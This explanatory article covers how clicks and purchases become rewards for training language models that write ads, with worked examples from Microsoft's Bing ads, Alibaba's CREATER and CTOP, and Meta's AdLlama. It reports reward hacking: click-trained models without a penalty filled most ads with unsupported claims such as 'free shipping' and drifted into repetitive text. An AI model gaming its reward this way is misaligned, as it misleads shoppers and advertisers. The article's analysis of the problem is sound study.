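# Clicks and purchases as training rewards for persuasive text

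## How clicks and purchases become a training signal

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by training on large collections of text. Advertisers and online platforms use them to write ad copy, product titles, marketing emails and headlines. Companies can record what people do after seeing these texts online, and some use the records as training material so that the models write more text like the text that led to clicks or purchases. The practice is older than ChatGPT. In their survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising*, Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang (2023) credit a 2019 system with pioneering reinforcement learning for ad text, with predicted clicks as the reward. Of the 24 papers they selected, 21 had at least one author from industry, so much of what outsiders know about the subject comes from the companies that do it.

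### From impression to purchase

Suppose a platform shows a shop's ad for walking boots 100,000 times. Each showing to one person is an impression. Suppose 3,100 of those impressions lead to a click, and 62 of those clicks lead to a purchase. Advertisers call the action they want after a click a conversion. Here it is a purchase, but for another advertiser it might be a sign-up.

Real conversion rates after a click can be much lower. In *Entire Space Multi-Task Model*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2018) published a log from the recommendation system of Taobao, a shopping site owned by their employer, Alibaba. The log contains 84 million impressions, 3.4 million clicks and about 18,000 conversions.

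| Rate | Formula | Boots example | Taobao log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate (CTR) | clicks ÷ impressions | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Post-click conversion rate | conversions ÷ clicks | 2% | 0.5% |
| Click-and-conversion rate (CTCVR) | conversions after a click ÷ impressions | 0.062% | 0.021% |

CTCVR is the product of the other two rates, 3.1% × 2% = 0.062%. "Conversion rate" alone is ambiguous because Ma and colleagues divide conversions by clicks, while others divide them by impressions.

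A text can raise one rate and lower another. If a new headline doubled the boots ad's CTR to 6.2% but only 1% of the clicks led to a sale, CTCVR would stay at 0.062%, so the shop would get twice as many visitors but the same income.

A company runs an A/B test to find out which of two texts works better. It randomly assigns people to one version or the other and compares the results. *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023), a paper written at Apple, likens the method to a randomized clinical trial. Random assignment matters because wording is a small part of what makes people click, along with the picture, the product and the audience. Without it, one text may look better only because the platform showed it to people who click a lot.

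### Why most systems use clicks

Small rates are hard to measure. Say the shop has a second text and wants to know whether its CTR is 3.3% rather than 3.1%, which is roughly the gain that Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, reported for Meta's click-trained model AdLlama. Zhou and colleagues give the standard formula for the number of impressions *n* that each version needs:

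n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ δ²

Here *p* is the average of the two rates (0.032) and δ is the gap between them (0.002). The two *z* terms depend on how much risk of error the tester accepts. A common choice is a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of announcing a difference when none exists, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ. With these values, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, and the formula gives about 121,600 impressions per version.

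If the shop compares purchases instead, and we assume that 2% of clicks end in a purchase under either text, it has to tell apart rates of 0.062% and 0.066%. The relative difference is the same as before, but because the rates are fifty times smaller, the shop needs about fifty times as many impressions, or about 6.3 million per version. With only 121,600 impressions per version, it would expect about 75 purchases from one text and 80 from the other, while chance alone typically moves each count by about nine. If 0.5% of clicks ended in a purchase, as on Taobao, the shop would need around 25 million impressions per version.

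Even these numbers are optimistic, because the formula treats every impression as independent, but the same person often appears in the records several times. In a worked example by Zhou and colleagues, the standard formula gave a required sample of 1,440 sessions, while a formula that allowed for repeat visits gave nearly 4,000. One real test needed four weeks, although the standard formula had estimated one week.

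Most systems therefore train on clicks, even when purchases are the real goal, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge is the case at Meta. A platform with billions of impressions can still train a model to predict purchases from patterns across many products. Ma and colleagues warn that a model trained only on impressions that led to clicks, about 4% of the total in their data, must then make predictions for everyone, including the many people unlike those who clicked. They instead trained on all impressions to predict both the probability of a click (CTR) and the probability of a click followed by a purchase (CTCVR). The part of their model that predicts purchases also used what the part that predicts clicks had learned about users and products.

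### From records to a trained model

The simplest way to use the records is supervised fine-tuning, in which the company collects texts that did well and trains the language model to imitate them. This training raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive word of the chosen texts. Murakami and colleagues list several refinements. One system gave more weight to training examples with better click records. Another sorted past ads into bands by CTR and labeled each ad with a code for its band, so that a user could later request text with the code for the top band. However, imitation can teach the model dull wording, because a dull ad for a popular product can have a higher CTR than a good ad for an unpopular one.

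Preference pairs remove much of this problem. A pair consists of two texts for the same task, with the better one marked. For the boots, both texts would accompany the same picture and go to the same kind of audience, and the one with the higher CTR would count as preferred. The label is still noisy. If the true rates are 3.1% and 3.3% and each text has 2,000 impressions, the text with the higher true rate comes out ahead only a little over 60% of the time. Training can still work because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many pairs, although a bias that runs the same way in every pair does not.

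A pile of pairs covers only texts that people have already seen, whereas a model in training writes new ones, for which no click record exists. The usual answer is a reward model, a second model that predicts how well a new text would do. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, engineers commonly build one from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs a single number, the reward *r*. They fit it to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two rewards into a probability that text A beats text B:

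P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted chance that one text beats another depends only on the gap between their rewards. Equal rewards give each text a 50% chance, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward text 73% and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The error for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the winner. The error is 0.31 if the model gave the winner 73% and 1.31 if it gave the winner 27%. Training adjusts the model to shrink the average error, which pushes the rewards of winning texts up and those of losing texts down.

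Reinforcement learning then runs as a loop. The language model receives a text, such as the shop's original ad, and writes new versions. The reward model scores them, so no customer sees them during training. An algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring versions more likely.

Left alone, the loop can drive the language model towards strange text that happens to score well. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Writing *x* for the task, *y* for the text, π for the model in training and π₀ for the starting model, they maximize

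average reward r(x, y) − β × KL

The KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) term is the average of log(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)) over the texts that the model in training writes. If that model is ten times as likely as the starting model to produce an ad, the logarithm is 2.3. If both are equally likely to produce it, the logarithm is zero. The number β sets how strongly the model is penalized for drifting from the starting model. Lambert describes this penalty as part of most such training as of 2026.

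### The shortcut: direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the loop. They started from the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution. The best possible model takes the starting model's probability for each text and multiplies it by exp(r ÷ β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, this equation expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities:

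r(x, y) = β × log(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)) + a constant for the task

Calculating the constant takes a great deal of computation. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same task, so the constant cancels out. The probability that one text beats another then depends only on the language model and its starting point, and engineers can fit this formula to the pairs directly. Each update raises the winning text's probability relative to the starting model and lowers the losing text's, with larger steps for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

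Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is simpler to run and takes less compute. But with click data, the basic form of DPO trains the model only on pairs of already published texts, so the model never gets a score for new text.

### Over-optimization

A reward model is an estimate, and a strong optimizer will exploit its errors. Over-optimization, also called reward hacking, is training so hard on an imperfect score that the score keeps rising while the real aim suffers. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized model gets better at earning the reward even on new examples, but the reward is the wrong measure of the real aim.

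Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in an artificial setting where the true score was known. They used one reward model in place of human judges, treated its scores as the true ones, and trained other reward models on its judgments. As they optimized a language model against these copies, its true score first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL drift, and then fell. For a given amount of drift, adding a KL penalty raised the score from the copy but brought no measurable gain in the true score. It seems best to think of the penalty as limiting how far training goes without making the reward more accurate. Rafailov et al. reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that a curve of the same form fits DPO and its relatives, although these methods train no separate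 reward model.

How much drift is safe depends on how much data stands behind the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that under simple assumptions the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the permitted KL drift. Drift beyond about log M gains nothing and risks over-optimization. They checked the formula with a large reward model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million, a hundredfold increase, raises the ceiling by only about 22%.

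This result does not address a further problem in advertising, where comparisons by CTR reflect clicks rather than the advertiser's true goal. In the setup of Aouad and colleagues, comparisons reflect the true goal apart from random noise, so more of them bring the reward model closer to it. With unlimited CTR data, a reward model would predict clicks perfectly but could still favour a headline that attracts many visitors who buy nothing.

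### Clicks compared with paid raters

Engineers developed most of these methods for chatbots, using paid raters instead of customers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same request, and their choices become the preference pairs. This work is slow and expensive, and Lambert puts a small contract for such data at around $500,000. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) screened their raters with a test, trained them and gave them detailed instructions, but the raters still agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) raised agreement with the researchers' own choices from 72% to 77% by taking the majority verdict of three raters.

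A company that already runs ads can collect clicks at almost no extra cost. Clicks are far more numerous than deliberate ratings, and they come from the ads' real audience, who don't know they are rating anything. A click-through rate (CTR) over thousands of impressions combines thousands of individual decisions about whether to click.

A company that uses clicks instead of raters can no longer choose the criteria for judging the text. A rater reads both texts and can follow an instruction to mark down a false claim; Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A person scrolling past the boots ad usually sees one version, perhaps for a second, and either clicks or does not. A false promise that the boots are waterproof will get as many clicks as a true one. Because the reward doesn't measure accuracy, a company that cares about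 it has to add a separate check.

### Clicks and persuasion

Persuasion is a change that a message causes in what someone believes, intends or does. A click on the boots ad may be a sign of it. A person who had planned to wear old trainers on a walking holiday may read the ad, decide that boots are worth the money and click. Another person may click out of curiosity about an odd headline. A third may have already decided to buy boots that week and click because the ad is relevant and close at hand. All three leave the same record, one impression and one click, so a reward model trained on such records cannot distinguish between them. Murakami and colleagues describe a high CTR as a sign of better engagement, which is a weaker claim than saying that the ad persuaded people.

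An A/B test narrows the possibilities a little. If people were shown one of the two texts at random and one drew more clicks, the wording caused the extra clicks and, in that limited sense, changed what people did. The test doesn't show whether anyone thinks differently about boots. Purchases are closer to what the shop wants, but the third person in the example would have bought a pair anyway. To find out how many customers are like that, the shop would need a comparison group that never saw the ad.

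## Search ads at Microsoft and product titles at Alibaba

The 2019 system that Murakami and colleagues credit as the pioneer came from Microsoft, which sells the ads on its search engine, Bing. Hughes, Chang and Zhang (2019) described it in *Generating Better Search Engine Text Advertisements with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The system wrote search ads from an advertiser's landing page, the web page that opens after a click. According to a summary by Paper Digest (2019), the model learned to imitate existing ads and, at the same time, to raise the click-through rate (CTR) that a separate model predicted for its ads.

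### Self-critical training

A predicted CTR of 3.3% means little by itself, because it could be high for boots and low for concert tickets. Self-critical reinforcement learning gets around this by comparing two ads that the model writes for the same landing page. The model writes the first by drawing each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns. It writes the second by always taking the likeliest word. The click predictor scores both, and training changes the probability of the first ad in proportion to

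predicted CTR of the random ad − predicted CTR of the likeliest-word ad

If the random boots ad scores 3.6% and the other scores 3.1%, every word of the random ad becomes more likely, whereas a score of 2.8% would make its words less likely. Both ads sell the same boots, so dull wording isn't rewarded just because the product is popular. *Ad Headline Generation using Self-Critical Masked Language Model*, by Kanungo, Negi and Rajan at Amazon, applies the same idea to headlines that cover several products at once.

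The 2019 system was not ready for customers. A second Microsoft team, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), criticized it in *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements* because more than 15% of its ads were nonsense, broken or otherwise bad, and because Hughes and colleagues ran no live test. The second team set out to build a version that Bing could use.

### A reward for more than clicks

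Wang and colleagues started with a model that had already learned general English from sources such as Wikipedia. They fine-tuned it on about 6 million ads by human advertisers, then trained it on clicks. Their click predictor learned from 207 million records of ads that users had or had not clicked. Given a random clicked record and a random unclicked one, it scored the clicked one higher about 83% of the time. It also accounted for an ad's position on the page, since an ad at the top gets more clicks whatever its wording.

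The records covered only human-written ads. The researchers chose this deliberately, because showing half-trained ads to real users might drive them away. But it left the predictor unreliable on machine-written text, and they expected the model to exploit that with odd ads made up of fragments of attractive phrases. They also expected it to learn that "free shipping" attracts clicks whether or not the shop offers it. Their reward for an ad therefore had three parts:

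reward = predicted click rate + 0.1 × words matching the advertiser's own ad − 0.1 × penalty points for unsupported claims

The second part keeps the model close to text on which the predictor is accurate. For the third, the researchers looked for the common words and phrases that raised predicted clicks most, and picked out the risky ones by hand. The model lost three points for each phrase that made a factual claim, such as "free ship" or "lowest price", unless the phrase appeared on the landing page. It lost one point for each vaguer word, such as "official" or "luxury", unless the word appeared on the landing page or in the advertiser's own ad.

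These numbers make a false claim expensive. An invented offer of free shipping costs 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and a typical ad's whole predicted click rate was also about 0.3. (Real click rates are far lower. The researchers trained the predictor on two unclicked ads for every clicked one, which inflates its scores.)

They tested two models without the penalty, one given only the landing page and the other also given the user's search query.

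| Training | Predicted click rate, page only | Ads with an unsupported phrase, page only | Predicted click rate, page and query | Ads with an unsupported phrase, page and query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No click training | 0.290 | 7.4% | 0.376 | 14.0% |
| Click training without the penalty | 0.357 | 84.0% | 0.558 | 89.2% |
| Click training with the full reward | 0.312 | 0.5% | 0.419 | 4.2% |

Without the penalty, almost every ad contained words like "official" and "free". This over-optimization happened even though the model was still rewarded for writing ads that resembled human ones. The penalty removed about two thirds of the page-only model's gain in predicted clicks, which suggests that much of the apparent gain had come from claims the landing pages did not support.

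The penalty can only catch phrases on the list. Trained judges checked 1,000 ads from each system against the advertisers' pages. They rated 94.8% of the page-only model's ads accurate after click training, slightly more than the 93.4% before it. About one in twenty of the click-trained ads still misinformed the reader in some way. On overall quality, the judges passed 92.9% of the click-trained ads, 90.9% of those from the same model before click training, and 69.2% of those from a system built on the 2019 design. Most of the progress in quality since 2019 therefore came from starting with a better language model.

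### Filling gaps instead of writing whole ads

Reinforcement learning on a model of this size was slow because the model needed a full pass through its network for every word of a training ad. One round through the 6 million ads took about 110 hours, compared with 11 for supervised fine-tuning. The model also learned less from the random ads than it might have, because one bad early word could ruin the rest of the ad, and training would then penalize the good words along with the bad.

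Wang and colleagues' masked-sequence method starts from the advertiser's ad and hides 70% of its words at random. The model fills each gap once with a randomly drawn word and once with the word it rates most likely, and the difference in reward determines whether training makes the random word more or less likely. It bases each choice on the landing page and the earlier visible words, not on the words it has filled in. It can therefore fill all the gaps in one pass, and a bad choice in one gap doesn't affect the next. A round of training took 24 hours.

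The drawback is that a model in use has no human ad to lean on. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each update by a ratio:

chance of the word when the model writes alone ÷ chance of the word in the gap-filling exercise

In the exercise, 30% of words stay as the advertiser wrote them and the model chooses the other 70%. Suppose the model gives a word the same probability, *p*, in both settings. The ratio is *p* divided by the word's chance of appearing in the exercise. For a word the advertiser did not use, that is *p* ÷ 0.7*p*, or 1.43. For one of the advertiser's own words, if *p* is 50%, it is 0.5 ÷ (0.3 + 0.35), or 0.77. At that probability, a successful new word moves the model nearly twice as far as one of the advertiser's own. With the same reward, the gap-filling version reached a higher predicted click rate than the word-by-word version (0.312 against 0.291) and made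 fewer unsupported claims.

### The live test on Bing

The researchers tested the model in Dynamic Search Ads, a Bing service in which advertisers supply landing pages and Microsoft writes the ads. Bing prepares these ads before anyone searches, so the model worked from the page alone. Several systems propose ads for each page, and a click predictor chooses which one to show.

Adding the click-trained model's ads to this pool raised clicks per results page by 1.31% and revenue per thousand results pages by 1.68%. The test ran for almost nine days, with more than 3.5 million impressions for each version, and both gains were statistically significant. Microsoft then put the system into regular use. For comparison, adding ads from a newer language model without click training had raised clicks by 1.63%. Some of each gain may have come from giving the predictor more ads to choose from.

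The pool held machine-written ads and text taken from landing pages, so the test did not show whether the model could beat human copywriters. The offline scores give some reason to doubt that it could. Wang and colleagues report a predicted click rate of 0.371 for human-written ads. The model given the search query scored 0.419, but the page-only model, the kind that went live, scored 0.312.

### Winners and losers at Alibaba

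Alibaba's researchers compared their systems' output directly with human-written text. In *CREATER*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2022) built a small model that turned customer reviews into ads for a mobile news feed. They first trained it on 1.5 million reviews to restore hidden passages about a given theme, such as taste.

The click data came from A/B tests between two ads that professional editors wrote from the same review and theme. The platform measured which ad got the higher click-through rate. The researchers discarded pairs with too few impressions, implausibly high click rates, or differences that could easily be chance. They kept 43,985 pairs from 4,047 advertisers.

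The model then learned from each pair by contrastive training, which pushes the winner and the loser apart. In one version, the error for a pair is

the larger of 0 and 1 − (log-probability of the winner − log-probability of the loser)

If the model finds both ads equally likely, the error is 1. The error falls to zero once the winner is about 2.7 times as likely as the loser, and beyond that point it no longer affects training. Another version compares internal representations instead of probabilities, and moves the review's representation closer to the winner's than to the loser's. Both versions resemble direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared a year later, but they do not measure the change from a starting model. Wei and colleagues also trained the model to imitate both ads, including the losers, which were still competent professional writing. They gave the contrast a weight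 of only 0.001.

In a one-week live test with over 12,000 advertisers and more than 10 million impressions, CREATER's ads had a 6.9% higher CTR than the advertisers' own texts. An older method, which gave more weight to training examples with better click records, had a 4.5% higher CTR. It is unclear how much of the difference between the methods came from the contrastive training, because CREATER was also pre-trained on reviews. In offline tests of how closely the output resembled winning ads, removing the pre-training lowered scores much more than removing the contrastive training.

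However, three judges who compared 50 samples ranked high-quality human ads first on average, ahead of CREATER's. Wei and colleagues attributed the gap to ads that weren't faithful to their source text. In their own showcase example, the source review described some fruit as fresh, sweet and well priced, and the model's ad added that the portions were big and that the fruit quenched thirst. Before release, a filter and a manual check rejected 5% to 10% of the generated texts.

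### A million items with several titles each

Paying editors to write every pair limits how much data a company can collect. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the competing texts instead. Their system, CTOP, writes item titles for display ads on a large shopping platform. Its model has about seven billion parameters, compared with CREATER's 129 million. Each item already had a human-written title, usually from the merchant or the platform, which served as the baseline.

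In a first experiment, the model wrote several titles for each of 1 million items. For two weeks, the platform showed an item's machine titles and its human title with equal probability, which kept it from steering views or better audiences towards the titles predicted to do well.

To get varied titles, the researchers let the model draw each word from the 100 most likely and set its temperature to 1.5, which brings the probabilities closer together. At this setting, a word that was ten times as likely as another becomes about 4.6 times as likely.

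As the number of titles per item rose, the share of machine titles that beat the human one fell from 41.0% to 25.9%, but more items had at least one winning machine title because each extra title was another chance to win. For example, five titles with a 30% chance each would give an item a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of at least one winner if their results were independent, compared with 41% for a single title with a 41% chance. The results are not independent, since all of an item's titles face the same human title and many are near copies of one another. A measure of word overlap among an item's titles rose from 0.54 with five titles to 0.68 with ten.

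Chen and colleagues blame the sampling method, which repeats the model's usual patterns and can produce poor wording at high temperatures. That explanation seems incomplete, because titles drawn in the same way should be equally good on average whether the model writes five or ten. Low traffic may have contributed, since splitting an item's views among more titles leaves more of them with no clicks, and a title without clicks cannot win. But low traffic probably isn't a full explanation either, because titles from the better sampling method that the researchers built later won about half the time regardless of how many there were.

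### Why plain DPO failed at first

The researchers next trained a model with plain DPO on 50,000 pairs of titles from live testing. In each pair, the preferred title was a machine title that had beaten the rejected human title. In a new A/B test, the trained model won only 42.1% of comparisons with human titles, while a model with a simple prompt and no click training won 41.0%.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to most items having too few views. They grouped the pairs by views, trained a separate model on each group and checked how often each model favoured the true winner in a set of well-measured pairs. The model trained on items with up to 100 views was right 52.3% of the time, compared with 54.9% for 101 to 500 views and 57.6% for more than 500. If two titles have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and get 100 views each, the better one comes out ahead only about 53% of the time, counting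 ties as half.

The researchers probably made this noise more harmful by keeping only the pairs that the machine title won, because every mistake then favored the machine title and the mistakes could not cancel out. Suppose 30% of machine titles are truly better than the human title, and a short test picks the right winner 55% of the time. Out of 1,000 machine titles, 165 of the 300 better ones would win, but so would 315 of the 700 worse ones. About two thirds of the winning titles would be worse than the human titles they beat, and DPO would train the model to prefer them.

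In the same example, if half of the machine titles were truly better, only 45% of the winners would be false. Better candidates therefore make the training data both cleaner and more useful, and improving them was the first part of the solution.

CTOP gives the model a successful title for another product and asks it to write in the same style, instead of relying on random word choices. The examples come from experts or from past ads with high click rates, and each includes tips that GPT-4 wrote in advance on how to imitate it. One pattern puts the main benefit in brackets before the product's name. For each product, the system finds the five most relevant examples and writes one title from each. These titles overlapped less, and about half of them beat the human title.

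### Weighting the pairs

The second part of the solution was to make better use of the noisy clicks. The researchers generated 1 million titles for 200,000 items and tested them for two weeks on 5% of the platform's traffic. At the same time, they ran a duplicate group with the same titles and share of traffic but different impressions. A title that won because it was better, and not by chance, should tend to win in the duplicate group too.

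This test supplied 500,000 winning pairs. CTOP multiplies each pair's DPO error by a weight:

weight = 2.5 × (the title's CTR lead ÷ the largest lead for that item) × confidence

Confidence is 1 if the machine title also beat the human title in the duplicate group, and 0.5 if it did not. Suppose the human title for the boots has a CTR of 3.0%, and two machine titles beat it with 3.6% and 3.3%. The first has the largest lead, 0.6 percentage points, so its weight before the confidence check is 2.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 2.5. The second leads by 0.3 points, so its weight is 2.5 × 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 1.25. If the first title then loses in the duplicate group, its weight drops to 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. If the second wins again, its weight stays at 1.25, and the two pairs influence training equally even though the first title's lead was twice as large.

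The weights are fairly crude. Dividing by the item's own largest lead means that its best title always gets the full 2.5 before the confidence check, even if it led by a hair. And a title exactly as good as the human one would pass the duplicate test about half the time. Even so, the weights helped. Chen and colleagues compared several methods on 1 million new items, again for two weeks on 5% of traffic:

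| Method | Items where the machine title won | CTR compared with human titles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating the most relevant example, no click training | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on each item's best title | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| Plain DPO | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| DPO with confidence weights | 58.5% | +3.79% |
| DPO with confidence and gain weights (CTOP) | 60.2% | +4.76% |

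Plain DPO, which had failed earlier with 42.1%, now won 56.0%. It had better candidates and ten times as many pairs, but both changed together, so their separate effects are unknown. The weights added another 4.2 percentage points. Confidence weights raised the share of items won more, while gain weights raised the overall CTR more. This fits their design, because confidence weights favour repeatable wins, which teach the model what works dependably, and gain weights favour large leads, which teach it what produces many extra clicks.

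CTOP went into use across the platform's ads in late 2024. On full traffic, it raised CTR by 1.11% and revenue per thousand views by 1.02% compared with human titles. For an ad with 3,100 clicks per 100,000 impressions, the CTR increase means about 34 more clicks. Chen and colleagues do not explain why the gain is so much smaller than the 4.76% in their test. They also do not report data on purchases. The rise in revenue does not show that purchases rose, because where advertisers pay by the click, extra clicks bring the platform money even if nobody buys anything. RELATE, a system at the Chinese search company Baidu, trains on predicted purchases as well as clicks.

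CTOP's training objective also lacks anything like Microsoft's penalty for unsupported claims. The prompt includes an instruction not to invent prices, promotions, shipping terms or endorsements, but the paper doesn't report how often the model followed it.

### How hard human copy is to beat

Chen and colleagues describe the human-written titles on the shopping platform as informative but often stuffed with keywords and hard to read. Even so, titles from a capable language model with a simple prompt got 9.83% fewer clicks. The model's titles were fluent, but they lacked something merchants had learned about their customers, or at least about which words attract shoppers' attention.

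The model's click-through rate (CTR) rose by about 16%, from 9.83% below that of the human titles to 4.76% above it. About two thirds of that gain only brought the model level with the merchants. The finished system still failed to beat the human title on about 40% of items, although part of that is noise, since a better title with few views will often lose by chance. The overall CTR is more reliable because it pools the clicks from all the items.

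The size of the gain also depends on who wrote the text used for comparison. CREATER's 6.9% gain was over texts that advertisers supplied, and Wei and colleagues designed it partly for small advertisers who cannot afford professional writers. None of these live tests separately compared machine-written text with the work of professional copywriters.

When the trained model did win, the change was sometimes small. For an electric toothbrush, a losing machine-written title began with the product's name in brackets and mentioned later that the toothbrush was waterproof, while CTOP's title began with the waterproof rating.

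## Meta's AdLlama and Facebook ad text

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, leaves the final choice of wording to the advertiser. In November 2023 it added Text Generation to Ads Manager, its website for setting up ad campaigns. An advertiser types in an ad, and a language model suggests new versions. The advertiser can use the suggestions as they are, edit them, ask for more, write alternatives by hand or ignore the tool. One ad can carry up to five versions of the text. Meta's delivery system, which decides which ad each person sees, then favours the versions that perform best.

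### Imitation first, then clicks

Meta built the tool on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, its own open chatbot model. It used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on pairs of original and rewritten ads. At first, a larger version of Llama 2 Chat wrote all the rewrites, following instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question". Meta later trained a second imitation model that also learned from rewrites by human contractors. Neither imitation model learned from clicks. According to Jiang and colleagues, the machine-written rewrites were more creative but contained more invented details, while the human ones were often better but less varied.

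Meta made AdLlama by further training the second imitation model on click records. Jiang and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with performance feedback (RLPF). It follows the usual steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback but uses click-through rates (CTRs) in place of raters' choices.

The records came from an older Meta feature, Multiple Text Options, in which advertisers write several versions of an ad themselves. The versions can share a picture, title and targeting settings and differ only in body text. The researchers kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that had at least 2,000 impressions on Facebook. From these they made about 7 million preference pairs.

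The researchers also tried training a reward model to predict each text's CTR directly. It was worse at ranking similar texts, which a model must do to choose between two ads for the same product.

### What 57% accuracy means

On pairs it had not seen in training, the reward model picked the text with the higher CTR about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of its apparent errors are probably due to inaccuracies in the recorded CTRs.

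If two ad texts have true CTRs of 3.3% and 3.1% and get 2,000 impressions each, the better text will have the higher measured CTR only about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. With 20,000 impressions each, this rises to about 87%.

If every pair had that gap and only 2,000 impressions per text, a perfect reward model would agree with the recorded winner only 64% of the time. A reward model that recognized the truly better text 75% of the time would agree in

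0.75 × 64% + 0.25 × 36% = 57% of pairs

This matches the reported accuracy. But 75% is probably too generous, since many real pairs have more impressions or wider gaps. If the records showed the right winner 80% of the time, an agreement of 57% would mean the reward model picked the better text in only about 62% of pairs.

### The training objective

The researchers then trained the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), drawing on about 5.5 million human-written ads. They maximized

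average of r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y)

The first term is the reward, and the second is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, here the second imitation model. The third is a penalty on length, which the researchers added because the model tended to write ads that were too long. They measured length in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes. If α were 0.01, an ad with 40 extra tokens would need 0.4 more reward to offset the penalty. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward lead of 0.4 means a predicted 60% chance of beating the shorter ad.

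The objective contains nothing like Microsoft's penalty for unsupported claims. The KL penalty discourages unusual text, but an invented discount can be perfectly usual.

PPO reliably raised the reward model's score, but after a certain number of training steps the ads read worse, with irrelevant or repetitive passages. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to over-optimization. To limit it, they chose a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, from before the problem became serious.

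They used two checks to find it. One was a second reward model, trained on a different part of the click data. If training exploits a quirk that only the first reward model has, the first score will keep rising while the second levels off or falls. This check would not detect a bias that runs through all of the records, because both models learned from the same kind of records and both scores would rise. The other check was a small set of comparisons by human judges, who can notice irrelevant text directly.

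### The test with 34,849 advertisers

Jiang and colleagues compared AdLlama with the second imitation model in an A/B test from 16 February to 25 April 2024. They randomly gave each of 34,849 US advertisers one of the two models. They counted impressions and clicks in Facebook's mobile feed for ads these advertisers created during the test, excluding brand ads, which are meant only to be seen.

| Measure | Imitation model | AdLlama | Difference |
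|---|---|---|---|
| CTR, raw | 3.04% | 3.44% | +13% |
| CTR, adjusted for differences between advertisers | about 3.1% | about 3.3% | +6.7% |
| Text versions created per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 | +18.5% |

Each raw figure is a group's total clicks divided by its total impressions, so large advertisers dominate it. Before the test, the average advertiser had about 16 million lifetime impressions, but the standard deviation was roughly nine times as large, so a few advertisers had far more than the average. If the biggest advertisers in the AdLlama group happened to have more attractive products, the raw comparison would overstate the model's effect.

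The researchers' main estimate comes from a regression that allows for such differences:

log(expected CTR) = 0.0651 × AdLlama + 0.593 × log(past CTR) + other terms

The AdLlama variable is 1 for advertisers who had the model and 0 for the rest. The other terms cover industry, budget, experience and similar traits, with a separate term for new advertisers without a reliable past CTR. In the formula, doubling past CTR raises expected CTR during the test by 51%, so past CTR is well worth including. Having AdLlama multiplies expected CTR by exp(0.0651), or 1.067, which is the 6.7% gain.

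The *p*-value was 0.0296, so a difference at least this large would appear about 3% of the time if the models were equally good. The standard error of 0.0299 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. AdLlama probably raised CTR, but the size of the gain is uncertain, and the raw figure is at the top of that range.

A separate analysis found more clicks per advertiser and no statistically significant change in impressions (the number of times Facebook showed the ads). The higher CTR therefore seems to come from extra clicks rather than fewer impressions.

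Better wording may not explain the whole gain. Advertisers with AdLlama created about the same number of ads but gave them more versions of the text, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. More versions also give the delivery system more to choose from, which could raise CTR even if the average suggestion were no better. Because the test changed both the quality and the number of texts, it cannot separate their effects.

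On the other hand, the 6.7% average gain includes advertisers who made little or no use of the suggestions. Only about 26% had created an ad with the tool's help between its launch and the start of the test. The gain on ads that did contain AdLlama's text could therefore be larger. The test doesn't show whether that text performs better than what advertisers write themselves, because both groups had a language model.

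### Sales and accuracy

The researchers describe the higher CTR as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but return depends on sales, and they report no purchase results. For the boots ad, a 6.7% gain in CTR would add about 208 visitors per 100,000 impressions, and about four sales if these visitors bought as often as the others.

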